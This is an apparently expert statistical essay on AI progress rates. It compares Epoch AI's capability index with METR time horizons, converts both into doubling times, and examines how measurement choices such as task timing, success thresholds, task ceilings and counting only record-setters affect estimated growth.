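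| Range of release dates | r with slopes 1 and 3 | r with slopes 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 3 years | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 5 years | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The pair with equal speeds has the lower correlation in every row, so a higher correlation doesn't show that two metrics have more similar speeds. Tripling one metric's speed raises the correlation because a steeper trend is larger relative to the noise.

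In this model, r is also the product of each metric's own correlation with release date. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and a general scale of AI capability. Two metrics that each had that correlation with release date would correlate with each other at about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, even if they had nothing else in common. This is a rough estimate, because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

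Real metrics usually share more than a trend, since a model that is unusually good for its release date on one test tends to be good on others. Date adjustment isolates this extra agreement, but it can't help us compare speeds because it removes the trend slopes β₁ and β₂.

Granger and Newbold recommended analysing both levels and changes, though they warned that taking changes doesn't solve every problem. Correlating the changes in two AI metrics would show whether the metrics speed up and slow down together. It wouldn't show whether they imply the same speed, because the calculation subtracts each metric's average change, which is its speed. To compare speeds, we should compare the average changes in a common unit.

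### Gains are harder to measure than levels

Psychologists have argued for decades about how well anyone can measure change. The argument depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. A reliability of 0.95 means that 5% of the variation is error.

Imagine that we test one model from each of many developers in January and test each developer's newest model in July. The scores have the same variance, s², and the same reliability both times, and the January scores correlate with the July scores. The variance of the gains is then 2s²(1 − correlation), because whatever the two sets of scores have in common cancels out. The errors don't cancel. If they are independent, they add up to 2s²(1 − reliability). Subtracting the error's share from 1 gives

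reliability of gains = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

With a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.90, the gains have a reliability of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5. The January and July rankings are both highly reliable, but half of the variation in developers' gains is noise. If the correlation were 0.80, the reliability of the gains would be 0.75. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* attributes the low reliability of gains to a correlation close to the reliability of the tests, which is common when people take a good test twice within a short time.

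Small measurement errors are enough to make two metrics disagree about who is improving fastest, even if they measure the same ability. If each metric had a reliability of 0.95 and their errors were independent, their levels would correlate at 0.95 but their gains at only 0.5.

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, however one adjusts them. They objected partly that errors in the first score distort the gain. If a developer's model scores too low in January by chance, the developer will probably appear to have made more progress by July than it did. They also required both scores to be on a common scale, so that an investigator can match a score on the first test to a comparable score on the second. This is hard to do for AI because researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with hard ones.

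According to Willett's summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Rogosa and Willett's 1983 paper used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) adds that textbooks usually assume equal variances before and after, the assumption that makes gains look least reliable. An effective treatment often helps some people more than others, so scores spread out. In the example above, if the July scores had twice the standard deviation of the January scores, the reliability of the gains would rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

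The critics have largely made their case that gains can be reliable, and *Review of issues about classical change scores* (2018) argues that researchers can drop the old negative beliefs about them. But the gains in any particular dataset may still be unreliable.

Reliability in this sense concerns differences between individuals, while most claims about the speed of AI progress concern the average or the frontier. If every developer's models improved by exactly 10 points, there would be no real differences to detect, so the reliability of the gains would be zero, but we could still measure the average gain very well. *The reliability paradox* examines this pattern in psychology experiments, where tasks that produce a robust effect on average can be poor at telling people apart.

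The accuracy of an average speed depends on how large the error is compared with the gain. Suppose a metric rises by 1 a year, again with noise of 0.3 in each score. The error in the difference between two scores is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, however far apart in time they are. That is 85% of the true gain over six months, but 14% of the gain over three years. If two metrics had the same true speed and each speed was estimated from two scores a year apart, the estimates would typically differ by about 0.6 a year because of noise alone.

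More data helps a lot, especially if it covers a longer period. A 1989 paper by Willett showed that measurements of individual change can become much more reliable when researchers add one or two rounds of testing to the traditional two. For the metric above, the error in the estimated yearly speed falls from 0.42 with two annual scores to 0.21 with three and 0.13 with four. Recent changes in the speed of AI progress are therefore hard to confirm. If the speed changed six months ago, the new speed has to be estimated from only six months of data.

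### IQ scores rose at different speeds

Different measures of intelligence have ranked people similarly while implying different speeds of progress. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a single general factor. This pattern closely resembles the agreement among AI benchmarks.

Average scores also rose for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically from the 1980s. Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so the rise appears only when we score people against older norms. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* gives worldwide totals for 1909 to 2013, the period Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek covered in their 2015 meta-analysis. The table's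 last column divides those totals by 10.4 decades.

| Type of test | Total gain (IQ points) | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (abstract reasoning and new problems) | about 35 | 3.4 |
| Full-scale | about 30 | 2.9 |
| Crystallized (knowledge from education and experience) | about 25 | 2.4 |

Fluid scores therefore rose about 40% faster than crystallized scores, and by the end the gap was 10 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports a slightly wider difference in rates, with gains of three to four points per decade for fluid intelligence and two for crystallized.

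Some differences are even larger than the worldwide averages show. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* (Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann, 2010) describes the pattern across countries and types of test as erratic, and notes that English-speaking countries seemed to have made only slight crystallized gains. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that researchers have found increases in abstract reasoning alongside declines in rote calculation.

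A simple model explains how tests can correlate and still drift apart:

score on subtest i = a_i + λ_i g + noise

Here g is a person's general ability, λ_i is how strongly the subtest depends on it, and a_i is the score that someone with g = 0 would get. Correlations between subtests depend on g and the λs but not on a_i, because a_i is the same for everyone tested at the same time. If schools begin to teach the kind of puzzle found in one subtest, and every pupil gains 5 points on it, the average on that subtest rises by 5, but the other averages and all the correlations within the new generation stay the same.

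If the whole rise had come from g, each subtest would have gained in proportion to its λ_i. Psychologists test a version of this idea called measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same underlying abilities get the same expected scores whatever their generation. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) tested five intelligence tests and found that measurement invariance didn't hold, so increases in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains.

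Psychologists still disagree about what this means for intelligence. As *To g or Not to g?* explains, some consider the Flynn effect "hollow", meaning that people got better at particular subtests without becoming more intelligent in general. Others reply that better living conditions allow people to specialize, so we should expect uneven gains.

How fast a combined score rises depends on its mix of tests. If we combine fluid and crystallized tests in equal parts, the worldwide gain is 30 points. The gain is 32.5 points with three parts fluid to one part crystallized, and 27.5 with one part fluid to three parts crystallized. All of these mixtures would rank people of the same generation in much the same order, because the two types of test correlate. The builder of an AI index faces the same choice when deciding how many mathematics, coding and general knowledge benchmarks to include.

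## How fast do the metrics say AI is improving, in a common unit?

The ECI and METR's time horizon use different units, so we have to convert one to the other's unit before comparing how fast AI is improving on each. Psychologists can compare gains on different IQ tests directly because those gains are all in IQ points.

Converting ECI scores into time horizons implies that those horizons double about every four months, close to METR's own figures since 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion is based on models that already had scores on both metrics. Doubling times on benchmarks in other fields, which don't require the conversion, range from 2.5 to 17 months.

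### Converting capability points into hours

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, related their capability scores to METR time horizons. About 26 models had both measures. The researchers picked roughly 60% of these models at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

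Single benchmarks usually predicted time horizons less well. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is surprising because SWE-bench Verified tests coding and METR's tasks are mostly software.

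The fitted line gives the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this is exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

To convert a speed, we need only the 3.69. The best available models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, so:

- The logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.55 ≈ 2.03 a year.
- The horizon itself is multiplied by e^2.03 ≈ 7.6 a year.
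- The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 ≈ 4.1 months.

The −4.58 drops out because it is a constant offset.

### How precise is the 4.1 months?

Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about 5 months in the main text but about 4 months in a footnote, which also gives the 7.6-fold yearly rise. The footnote matches the equation. A doubling every 5 months would mean a yearly rise of only 5.3-fold, and the line would need a slope of about 3.0 instead of 3.69.

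A doubling time of five months is still within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain is 0.45 to 0.67 units, which converts to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. This range treats the slope of 3.69 as exact, although it comes from only about 16 models. If the line fits those models as well as it fits the rest, the usual formula for a slope's error gives a margin of about 24% either way. With both uncertainties, the doubling time could be about 3 to 6 months.

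The conversion is much less reliable for a single pair of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22, which converts to 37 minutes, while METR measured 59 minutes. Between that model and GPT-5, released five and a half months later, METR's horizon grew 2.3-fold, equivalent to doubling every 4.4 months, while the converted horizon grew 4.9-fold, equivalent to doubling every 2.4 months. Errors of this size are consistent with an R² of 0.85 across many models.

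### METR's own doubling times

METR's rates are already in hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's November 2026 update, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The differences look larger as yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold for four months and 10-fold for 3.6.

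A single doubling time describes a trend only if growth is exponential. METR checked this for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing. Small differences in the early data could also put the logistic curve's estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

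The rate depends heavily on the period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time in METR's data, as of August 2025, at 135 days (4.4 months) so far that year, 185 days (6.1 months) in 2024 and about 210 days (6.9 months) historically. His figure for 2024 is about two months longer than METR's tentative one. Few frontier models come out in one year, so a single strong or weak release can change the slope, and neither figure is obviously wrong.

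The human task times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, far too little to explain the difference between seven months and 3.6 months.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. But this comparison may understate the growth, because the 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks. If those tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long, the switch would lower the measured horizon.

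### Repeating the conversion with current ECI scores

The published ECI uses a different scale from the one in the original paper. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, it put one doubling at about 5 points. At that rate, 14 points a year is about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

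This estimate is largely the first one on a new scale, so it adds little independent support for the 4.1 months. In the original units, a doubling takes ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 units. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 0.84 units. The published scale puts them 20 points apart, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points, close to Epoch AI's "roughly 5". The rounding alone makes some difference, since 14 points a year at 4.5 points per doubling gives a doubling time of 3.9 months.

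One reason to doubt that 5 points still equal a doubling is that Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The line fitted by Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 37 minutes, so many of the models behind the conversion had horizons in that range. Horizons there could double with unusually little improvement in ability. Models with horizons of many hours should need more points per doubling, and the old conversion would then make recent progress look too fast.

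The second reason is that the two trends follow different systems. Thirteen models set the ECI frontier between September 2024 and June 2026, and five of them were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, such as GPT-5.2 Pro. None of the five appears in METR's log of new measurements up to May 2026. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases.

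Later results allow a rough check of the old conversion of 5 points per doubling. GPT-5 had 150 points and a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By November 2026, leading models scored between about 166 (GPT-6 Astra, as first published) and 174 (Claude Fable 5.2). The conversion gives those scores horizons of 21 and 64 hours. METR's highest figure, 27 hours, falls inside that range, so the conversion hasn't failed badly, but the range is wide. Depending on which score is matched to the 27 hours, each doubling since GPT-5 has taken between 4.5 and 6.7 points. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every 3.9 to 5.7 months.

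The figure of 14 points a year may be out of date. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a pace of about 27 points a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI notes that older scores can shift slightly whenever it refits the index. But METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarized, also found that the company's pace of progress on the ECI had roughly doubled since October 2025. If the index is rising at 27 points a year, the old conversion gives a doubling every 2.2 months, much faster than METR's 3.6 months. Either the two metrics now give different speeds or a doubling takes more points than it used to, and we can't tell which without a new conversion.

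### Why the conversion makes the rates agree

Suppose that, among the models used for the conversion, both metrics rise in a straight line with release date t:

C = c + bt

log horizon = a + gt

The line that predicts log horizon from C then has a slope of g/b. To convert the ECI's speed, we multiply b by this slope, which gives b × g/b = g, METR's growth rate, whatever the ECI's speed was. If the index had risen by 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55, the fitted slope would have been half as large, and the doubling time would still have been 4.1 months.

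In practice the match is looser. Real models scatter around both lines, and the researchers fitted the 3.69 on a random sample of the shared models but took the 0.55 only from frontier models. METR's seven-month rate starts with GPT-2 in 2019, while the ECI has little reliable data from before 2023. This is probably why the converted rate is near METR's rate for recent years rather than its seven-month rate.

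Holding back 40% of the models doesn't solve the problem. The researchers chose them at random, so the held-back models came out in the same years as those used to fit the line. Since both metrics rise with release date, the line could predict the held-back models' horizons fairly well even if the metrics had little else in common. A harder test would be to fit the line to models released before 2025 and predict the horizons of later ones.

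The fit does provide some evidence, because the relation between capability and log horizon could have been curved, or there could have been no clear relation. A fairly straight line means that the two metrics moved roughly in step over those years. But the fit can't show that they independently implied the same speed.

Noise in the capability scores makes the converted doubling times too long. Random errors spread the scores out horizontally without changing the horizons, which flattens the fitted line. If noise makes up 10% of the variance in C, the slope will be about 10% too shallow, and a true doubling time of 3.7 months will appear as 4.1 months.

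We can estimate how large this bias might be by predicting C from log horizon instead, then inverting the fitted line. The inverted slope equals the original slope divided by R², or 3.69 / 0.85 ≈ 4.3 if R² was also 0.85 among the fitted models. This shortens the doubling time from 4.1 months to 3.5. The 4.1-month estimate is right if all the scatter comes from the horizons, and the 3.5-month estimate if it all comes from the capability scores. Horizons and scores both contain errors, so the true doubling time is probably in between.

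### Time horizons in other fields

Time horizons for other kinds of work allow a fairer comparison because they are already in human time and don't rely on a line fitted between two metrics. In July 2025, METR estimated how fast horizons were growing on nine benchmarks in fields including contest mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use and self-driving. The doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about 4 months.

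A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in one year and almost 800-fold in two, while one that doubles every 17 months grows 1.6-fold in one year and less than threefold in two.

For most of these benchmarks, METR didn't have the detailed records of human times and AI attempts that it has for its own tasks, but a horizon can still be estimated from an overall score and a rough idea of how long the tasks take people. If every task on a benchmark takes people about 10 minutes, a system that scores 50% has a horizon of 10 minutes. A system that scores 80% succeeds four times as often as it fails, so if the slope β of METR's success curve is 1, its horizon is 4 × 10 = 40 minutes. This estimate depends on the assumed slope because the benchmark has no tasks that long. With a slope of 0.5, the same score would mean a horizon of 160 minutes, and the growth rate from the first system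 to the second would be twice as high.

The estimates for single benchmarks are therefore noisy, and the extremes of the range are less reliable than the median. Self-driving, the slowest-improving field, fits the method worst because its horizon reflects how long a car drives before a person has to take over, which is different from finishing a task of known length. Video benchmarks have a similar problem, since a question about an hour-long video can be easy if the answer appears in one scene.

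METR concludes that other fields show similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. The difference in absolute horizons is well supported. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than those for software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate, so the ratio between them stayed roughly constant. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The middle of the nine growth rates are similar, but the full range is wide, with the longest doubling time nearly seven times the shortest.

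METR repeats this conclusion on its time horizon page, last updated in May 2026, but gives no newer doubling times for the other fields. The best evidence on how much growth rates differ between fields is therefore more than a year old and predates every model that now leads the rankings.

### The rates side by side

The table converts every rate into a doubling time and a yearly growth factor. For the ECI rows measured in points, the conversion is based on an assumption of 5 points per doubling. One of these rows uses Epoch AI's estimate that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024.

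| Metric | Period | Systems | Original unit | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 2019 to early 2025 | Frontier models | Hours | 7 | 3.3× |
| METR time horizon | From 2024 | Frontier models | Hours | about 4 | 8× |
| METR time horizon, Greenblatt's reading | January to August 2025 | Models tested by METR | Hours | 4.4 | 6.5× |
| METR time horizon | Reported November 2026 | Public frontier models | Hours | 3.6 | 10× |
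| ECI, original scale | Up to late 2025 | Frontier models | 0.55 units a year | 4.1 | 7.6× |
| ECI | Before April 2024 | Frontier models | 8 points a year | 7.5 | 3.0× |
| ECI | From September 2024 | Frontier reasoning models | 14 points a year | 4.3 | 7.0× |
| Nine benchmarks, median | Up to mid-2025 | Varies by field | Human time | about 4 | 8× |
| Nine benchmarks, fastest | Up to mid-2025 | Varies by field | Human time | 2.5 | 28× |
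| Nine benchmarks, slowest | Up to mid-2025 | Varies by field | Human time | 17 | 1.6× |

From 2024 on, the five METR and ECI rows all lie between 3.6 and 4.4 months, but they are not independent. Three measure METR's horizon over overlapping periods, and the other two were converted to months using a relationship fitted to that horizon. The median of the nine benchmarks is the most independent support for a figure near 4 months, though several of those benchmarks also test programming or mathematics.

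Small differences in doubling time also add up over a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold in a year, against 7-fold for one that doubles every 4.3 months. The data can't distinguish between growth rates this close. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the ECI and to METR's horizons, and found that too many of them fitted well to identify a precise growth rate.

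For software and similar work, a doubling every 3 to 6 months is a reasonable summary of the evidence since 2024. I wouldn't apply it to driving or other physical work, where the limited evidence suggests much slower progress.

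## Which measurement choices change a growth rate, and which only shift the level?

METR's time horizons depend on choices such as whom to time, which tasks to include and what success rate to require. Some of these choices change every horizon several-fold but don't affect the doubling time, because they change all systems' horizons by the same factor. Others hardly change most horizons but make progress look noticeably faster or slower, because their effect varies with release date or task difficulty.

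### Constant errors and drifting errors

Suppose the true time horizon H grows exponentially, so that log H = a + gt, where t is the release date and g is the growth rate. In the first line below, every measured horizon is wrong by the same factor, k. In the second, k changes with release date, so that log k = c + dt.

log(kH) = (a + log k) + gt

log(kH) = (a + c) + (g + d)t

An error of a constant percentage shifts only the level, while an error that drifts adds its own growth rate to the real one. If horizons really double every 4 months, but the measurements go from accurate to double the true value over two years, the measured horizon doubles seven times instead of six, and the doubling time appears to be 3.4 months.

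An error that depends on task length also changes the growth rate, because newer systems' horizons are measured on longer tasks. If recorded task length is proportional to true length raised to the power γ, the measured growth rate is γ times the true rate g.

A constant error still shifts when a trend crosses any threshold, by one doubling time for every factor of two. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If both double every 4 months, computer use will stay 21 to 27 months behind.

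Much of the error in METR's horizons is roughly constant across systems. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a task set that happens to contain easy ones will raise every system's horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revision of their original paper, therefore trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. Their 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days, about 19% either side of the estimate, while the interval for one system's horizon typically spans a factor of two in each direction.

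### Errors in human task times

METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and allowed for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks that no one completed and whose length METR had to estimate.

Varying the analysis changed the horizons a lot, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR's testers as a group were as unusual as one person typically is compared with another, the horizons would be all too long or all too short by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62.

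Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which is nearly a constant factor, so it mainly shifts the level. Even if the smallest increase fell on the oldest system and the largest on the newest, the trend would gain only a fifth of a doubling.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks and uses only the times of those who succeed, so the times for hard tasks may come from unusually fast people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the newest systems' horizons would be too low.

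Differences in tester speed between short and long tasks probably have little effect on the long-run trend. METR's tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or 13.3 doublings. If testers on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, METR would record 12.3 doublings, and a true doubling time of 4 months would appear as 4.3 months. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, made the same point about any error that varies with task length.

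Recent trends are less protected from errors in human task times. If the testers' speed doubled between 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, METR would record three doublings instead of four, and a 4-month doubling time would appear as 5.3 months. Kwa also relayed a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), estimated that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured times.

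### How mistimed easy tasks doubled a growth rate

An error that varies with task length has distorted one trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. They used the benchmark's own time estimates, which annotators had made by sorting tasks into bands such as "under 15 minutes" and "1 to 4 hours", rather than timing people.

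The researchers then timed their own contractors on six of the tasks. Four tasks from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, but the analysis had assumed 3.9 minutes for such tasks. Two tasks from the 1-to-4-hour band averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. So the estimates were about right for hard tasks but eight times too short for easy ones, which made the horizons of weak systems much too low.

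| System | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

The two columns rank the systems almost identically (rank correlation 0.94). But from Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted doubling time was 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

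Errors in the task times could account for the whole difference. The 1-to-4-hour band is 4.9 doublings above the shortest band on the annotators' scale, but only 2.0 doublings above it on the contractors' times. Six tasks are too few to determine how large the correction should be.

The annotators may not have been careless, since they were estimating for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's contractors started without that familiarity. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained its own software, two jobs that took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 14 and 19 times as long, while a job of about 20 minutes took them 5.5 times as long. If the gap is generally wider on shorter jobs, using experienced staff as the yardstick would lower every horizon and also make growth look faster.

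### Why 3 to 30 minutes is an easier rise than 30 minutes to 5 hours

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve that converts the logarithm of the time a task takes humans into the task's difficulty for AI. METR assumes this relationship is a straight line. The fitted curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

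A system's 50% horizon, h, is the task length whose difficulty matches its ability, so f(log h) = ability. By the chain rule,

growth rate of h = growth rate of ability / f′(log h)

where f′ is the steepness of the curve. On a flat stretch, f′ is small, and a little extra ability carries the horizon a long way.

Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.1 units of difficulty on the flat part of the curve and 1 unit on the steep part. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, on the flat part, takes 0.33 units of ability, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, on the steep part, takes 3.3. If ability grew by a steady 2 units a year, the first rise would take two months and the second would take 20. On a chart of horizons, progress would seem to be fast at first and then slow sharply, although ability had grown at the same pace.

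METR's published chart doesn't show such a jump, because its method fits a straight line through the flat stretch and uses each system's results on every task, including tasks far from its horizon. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates into minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's trend is therefore a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, but its horizons in minutes are doubtful for some systems. The corrections are largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

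This result also weakens one objection to converting ECI points into doublings, since the published horizons don't seem to have grown unusually fast over the range of task lengths where difficulty levels off. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, but they warn that difficulty may not follow a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. It could level off again or climb more steeply.

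### The success rate

METR calculates an 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β is the steepness of a system's success curve. If all systems have the same β, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. The rates can differ only if β changes over time.

The two horizons have doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 and 207 days in the revised paper), so the ratio between them hasn't changed much. This agreement is a weak robustness check. Kwa notes that the two horizons aren't fully independent, because a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that giving every system the same β predicted results on unseen tasks best. With a shared β, the two doubling times would be identical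 by construction.

People can also disagree about what 80% success means. Moss distinguished success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from success on a task picked at random, which might be unusually hard. For one recent system, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is meant to be closer to the second definition, and one of them had built a similar statistical model whose 80% horizons were twice METR's. These differences in level are large, but Moss found that the two definitions gave trends with the same slope. Switching between them moved the dates in Moss's forecasts by only one to two years.

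Setting a different success threshold for each task, instead of one threshold for all tasks, can change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The two doubling times differ because people's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly than the AI's. If the AI's success curve has steepness β and the human curve has steepness γ, and neither changes, the point where they cross moves β / (β − γ) times as fast as the AI's 50% horizon. A human curve 72% as steep as the AI's gives a factor of 3.6, about the ratio of the two doubling times. The factor grows without limit as the human curve's steepness approaches the AI's.

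Both rates can be right. The slower one measures growth in the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, and the faster one measures how quickly AI is overtaking a particular group of people. It would be a mistake to use the 1.9-month figure to forecast when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time.

### Floors and ceilings

Tests measure poorly at both ends of their range. GPT-3 scored zero on all of METR's longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks, each a few seconds long, to give the earliest systems a measurable horizon. Horizons doubled every 207 days when the short tasks and earlier systems were included, and every 172 days when the short tasks were left out and only systems from 2023 onwards were counted. The difference was within the margin of error, though combining the short and long tasks could itself create a bend in the trend.

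Errors at the ceiling are more serious for current estimates of speed, because they fall almost entirely on the newest systems. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task set. Even in the middle of the range, METR had few tasks. According to shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), only 14 tasks lasted 1 to 4 hours, the range that leading systems were passing through in 2025.

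METR's own review found several choices that matter much more for recent systems than for old ones:

- A technical mistake had made the fitted success curves too shallow. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had a smaller effect on earlier systems, and tended to raise the horizons of the weakest ones.
- Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the imaginary system was strictly better.
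- Leaving out tasks that METR had published cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems moved by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks.
- The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but made little difference to systems before Opus 4.5.

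These corrections mostly push in the same direction, so recent growth may have been slower than the headline figures imply. One version of the last correction puts Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes. This lengthens the doubling time from 3.2 to 3.9 months when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes, about eleven and a half months earlier), but only from 5.8 to 6.1 months when measured from GPT-2 (2 seconds, in 2019). METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and that most of the alternatives it tried stayed within the published intervals.

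### Changing the tasks

Adding harder tasks can remove a ceiling, but it can also change the measured growth rate. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that these changes substantially raised METR's estimates of the rate of progress. The new rate may well be more accurate, since the old set had too few long tasks to measure recent systems properly.

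Joining scores from two task sets into one series can distort the growth rate. For example, the doubling time of 4.2 months between March 2025 and November 2026 relies on the 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues obtained on new tasks. If those tasks gave readings half as high as the old ones would have, the true doubling time would be 3.5 months. Evaluators can check for such a step by running some older systems on the new tasks and comparing each system's horizons on the two sets. A single correction removes the step if the ratio between the horizons is constant, but if the ratio varies between systems, the two sets also give different growth rates.

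### Counting only record-setters

Analysts who track the frontier leave out systems that didn't set a record, and this can change the estimated growth rate. A line through METR's horizons for all six systems in the table above gives a doubling time of about 5.1 months. Leaving out Claude 3 Opus, which scored below an older version of GPT-4, raises the doubling time to 5.7 months, an increase of more than 10%.

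In this case the record-only trend is slower because the omitted system came early and scored low. Leaving out weak recent systems would make the trend faster. If developers begin to release many small, cheap models, the average score of all releases may stop rising while the best models keep improving.

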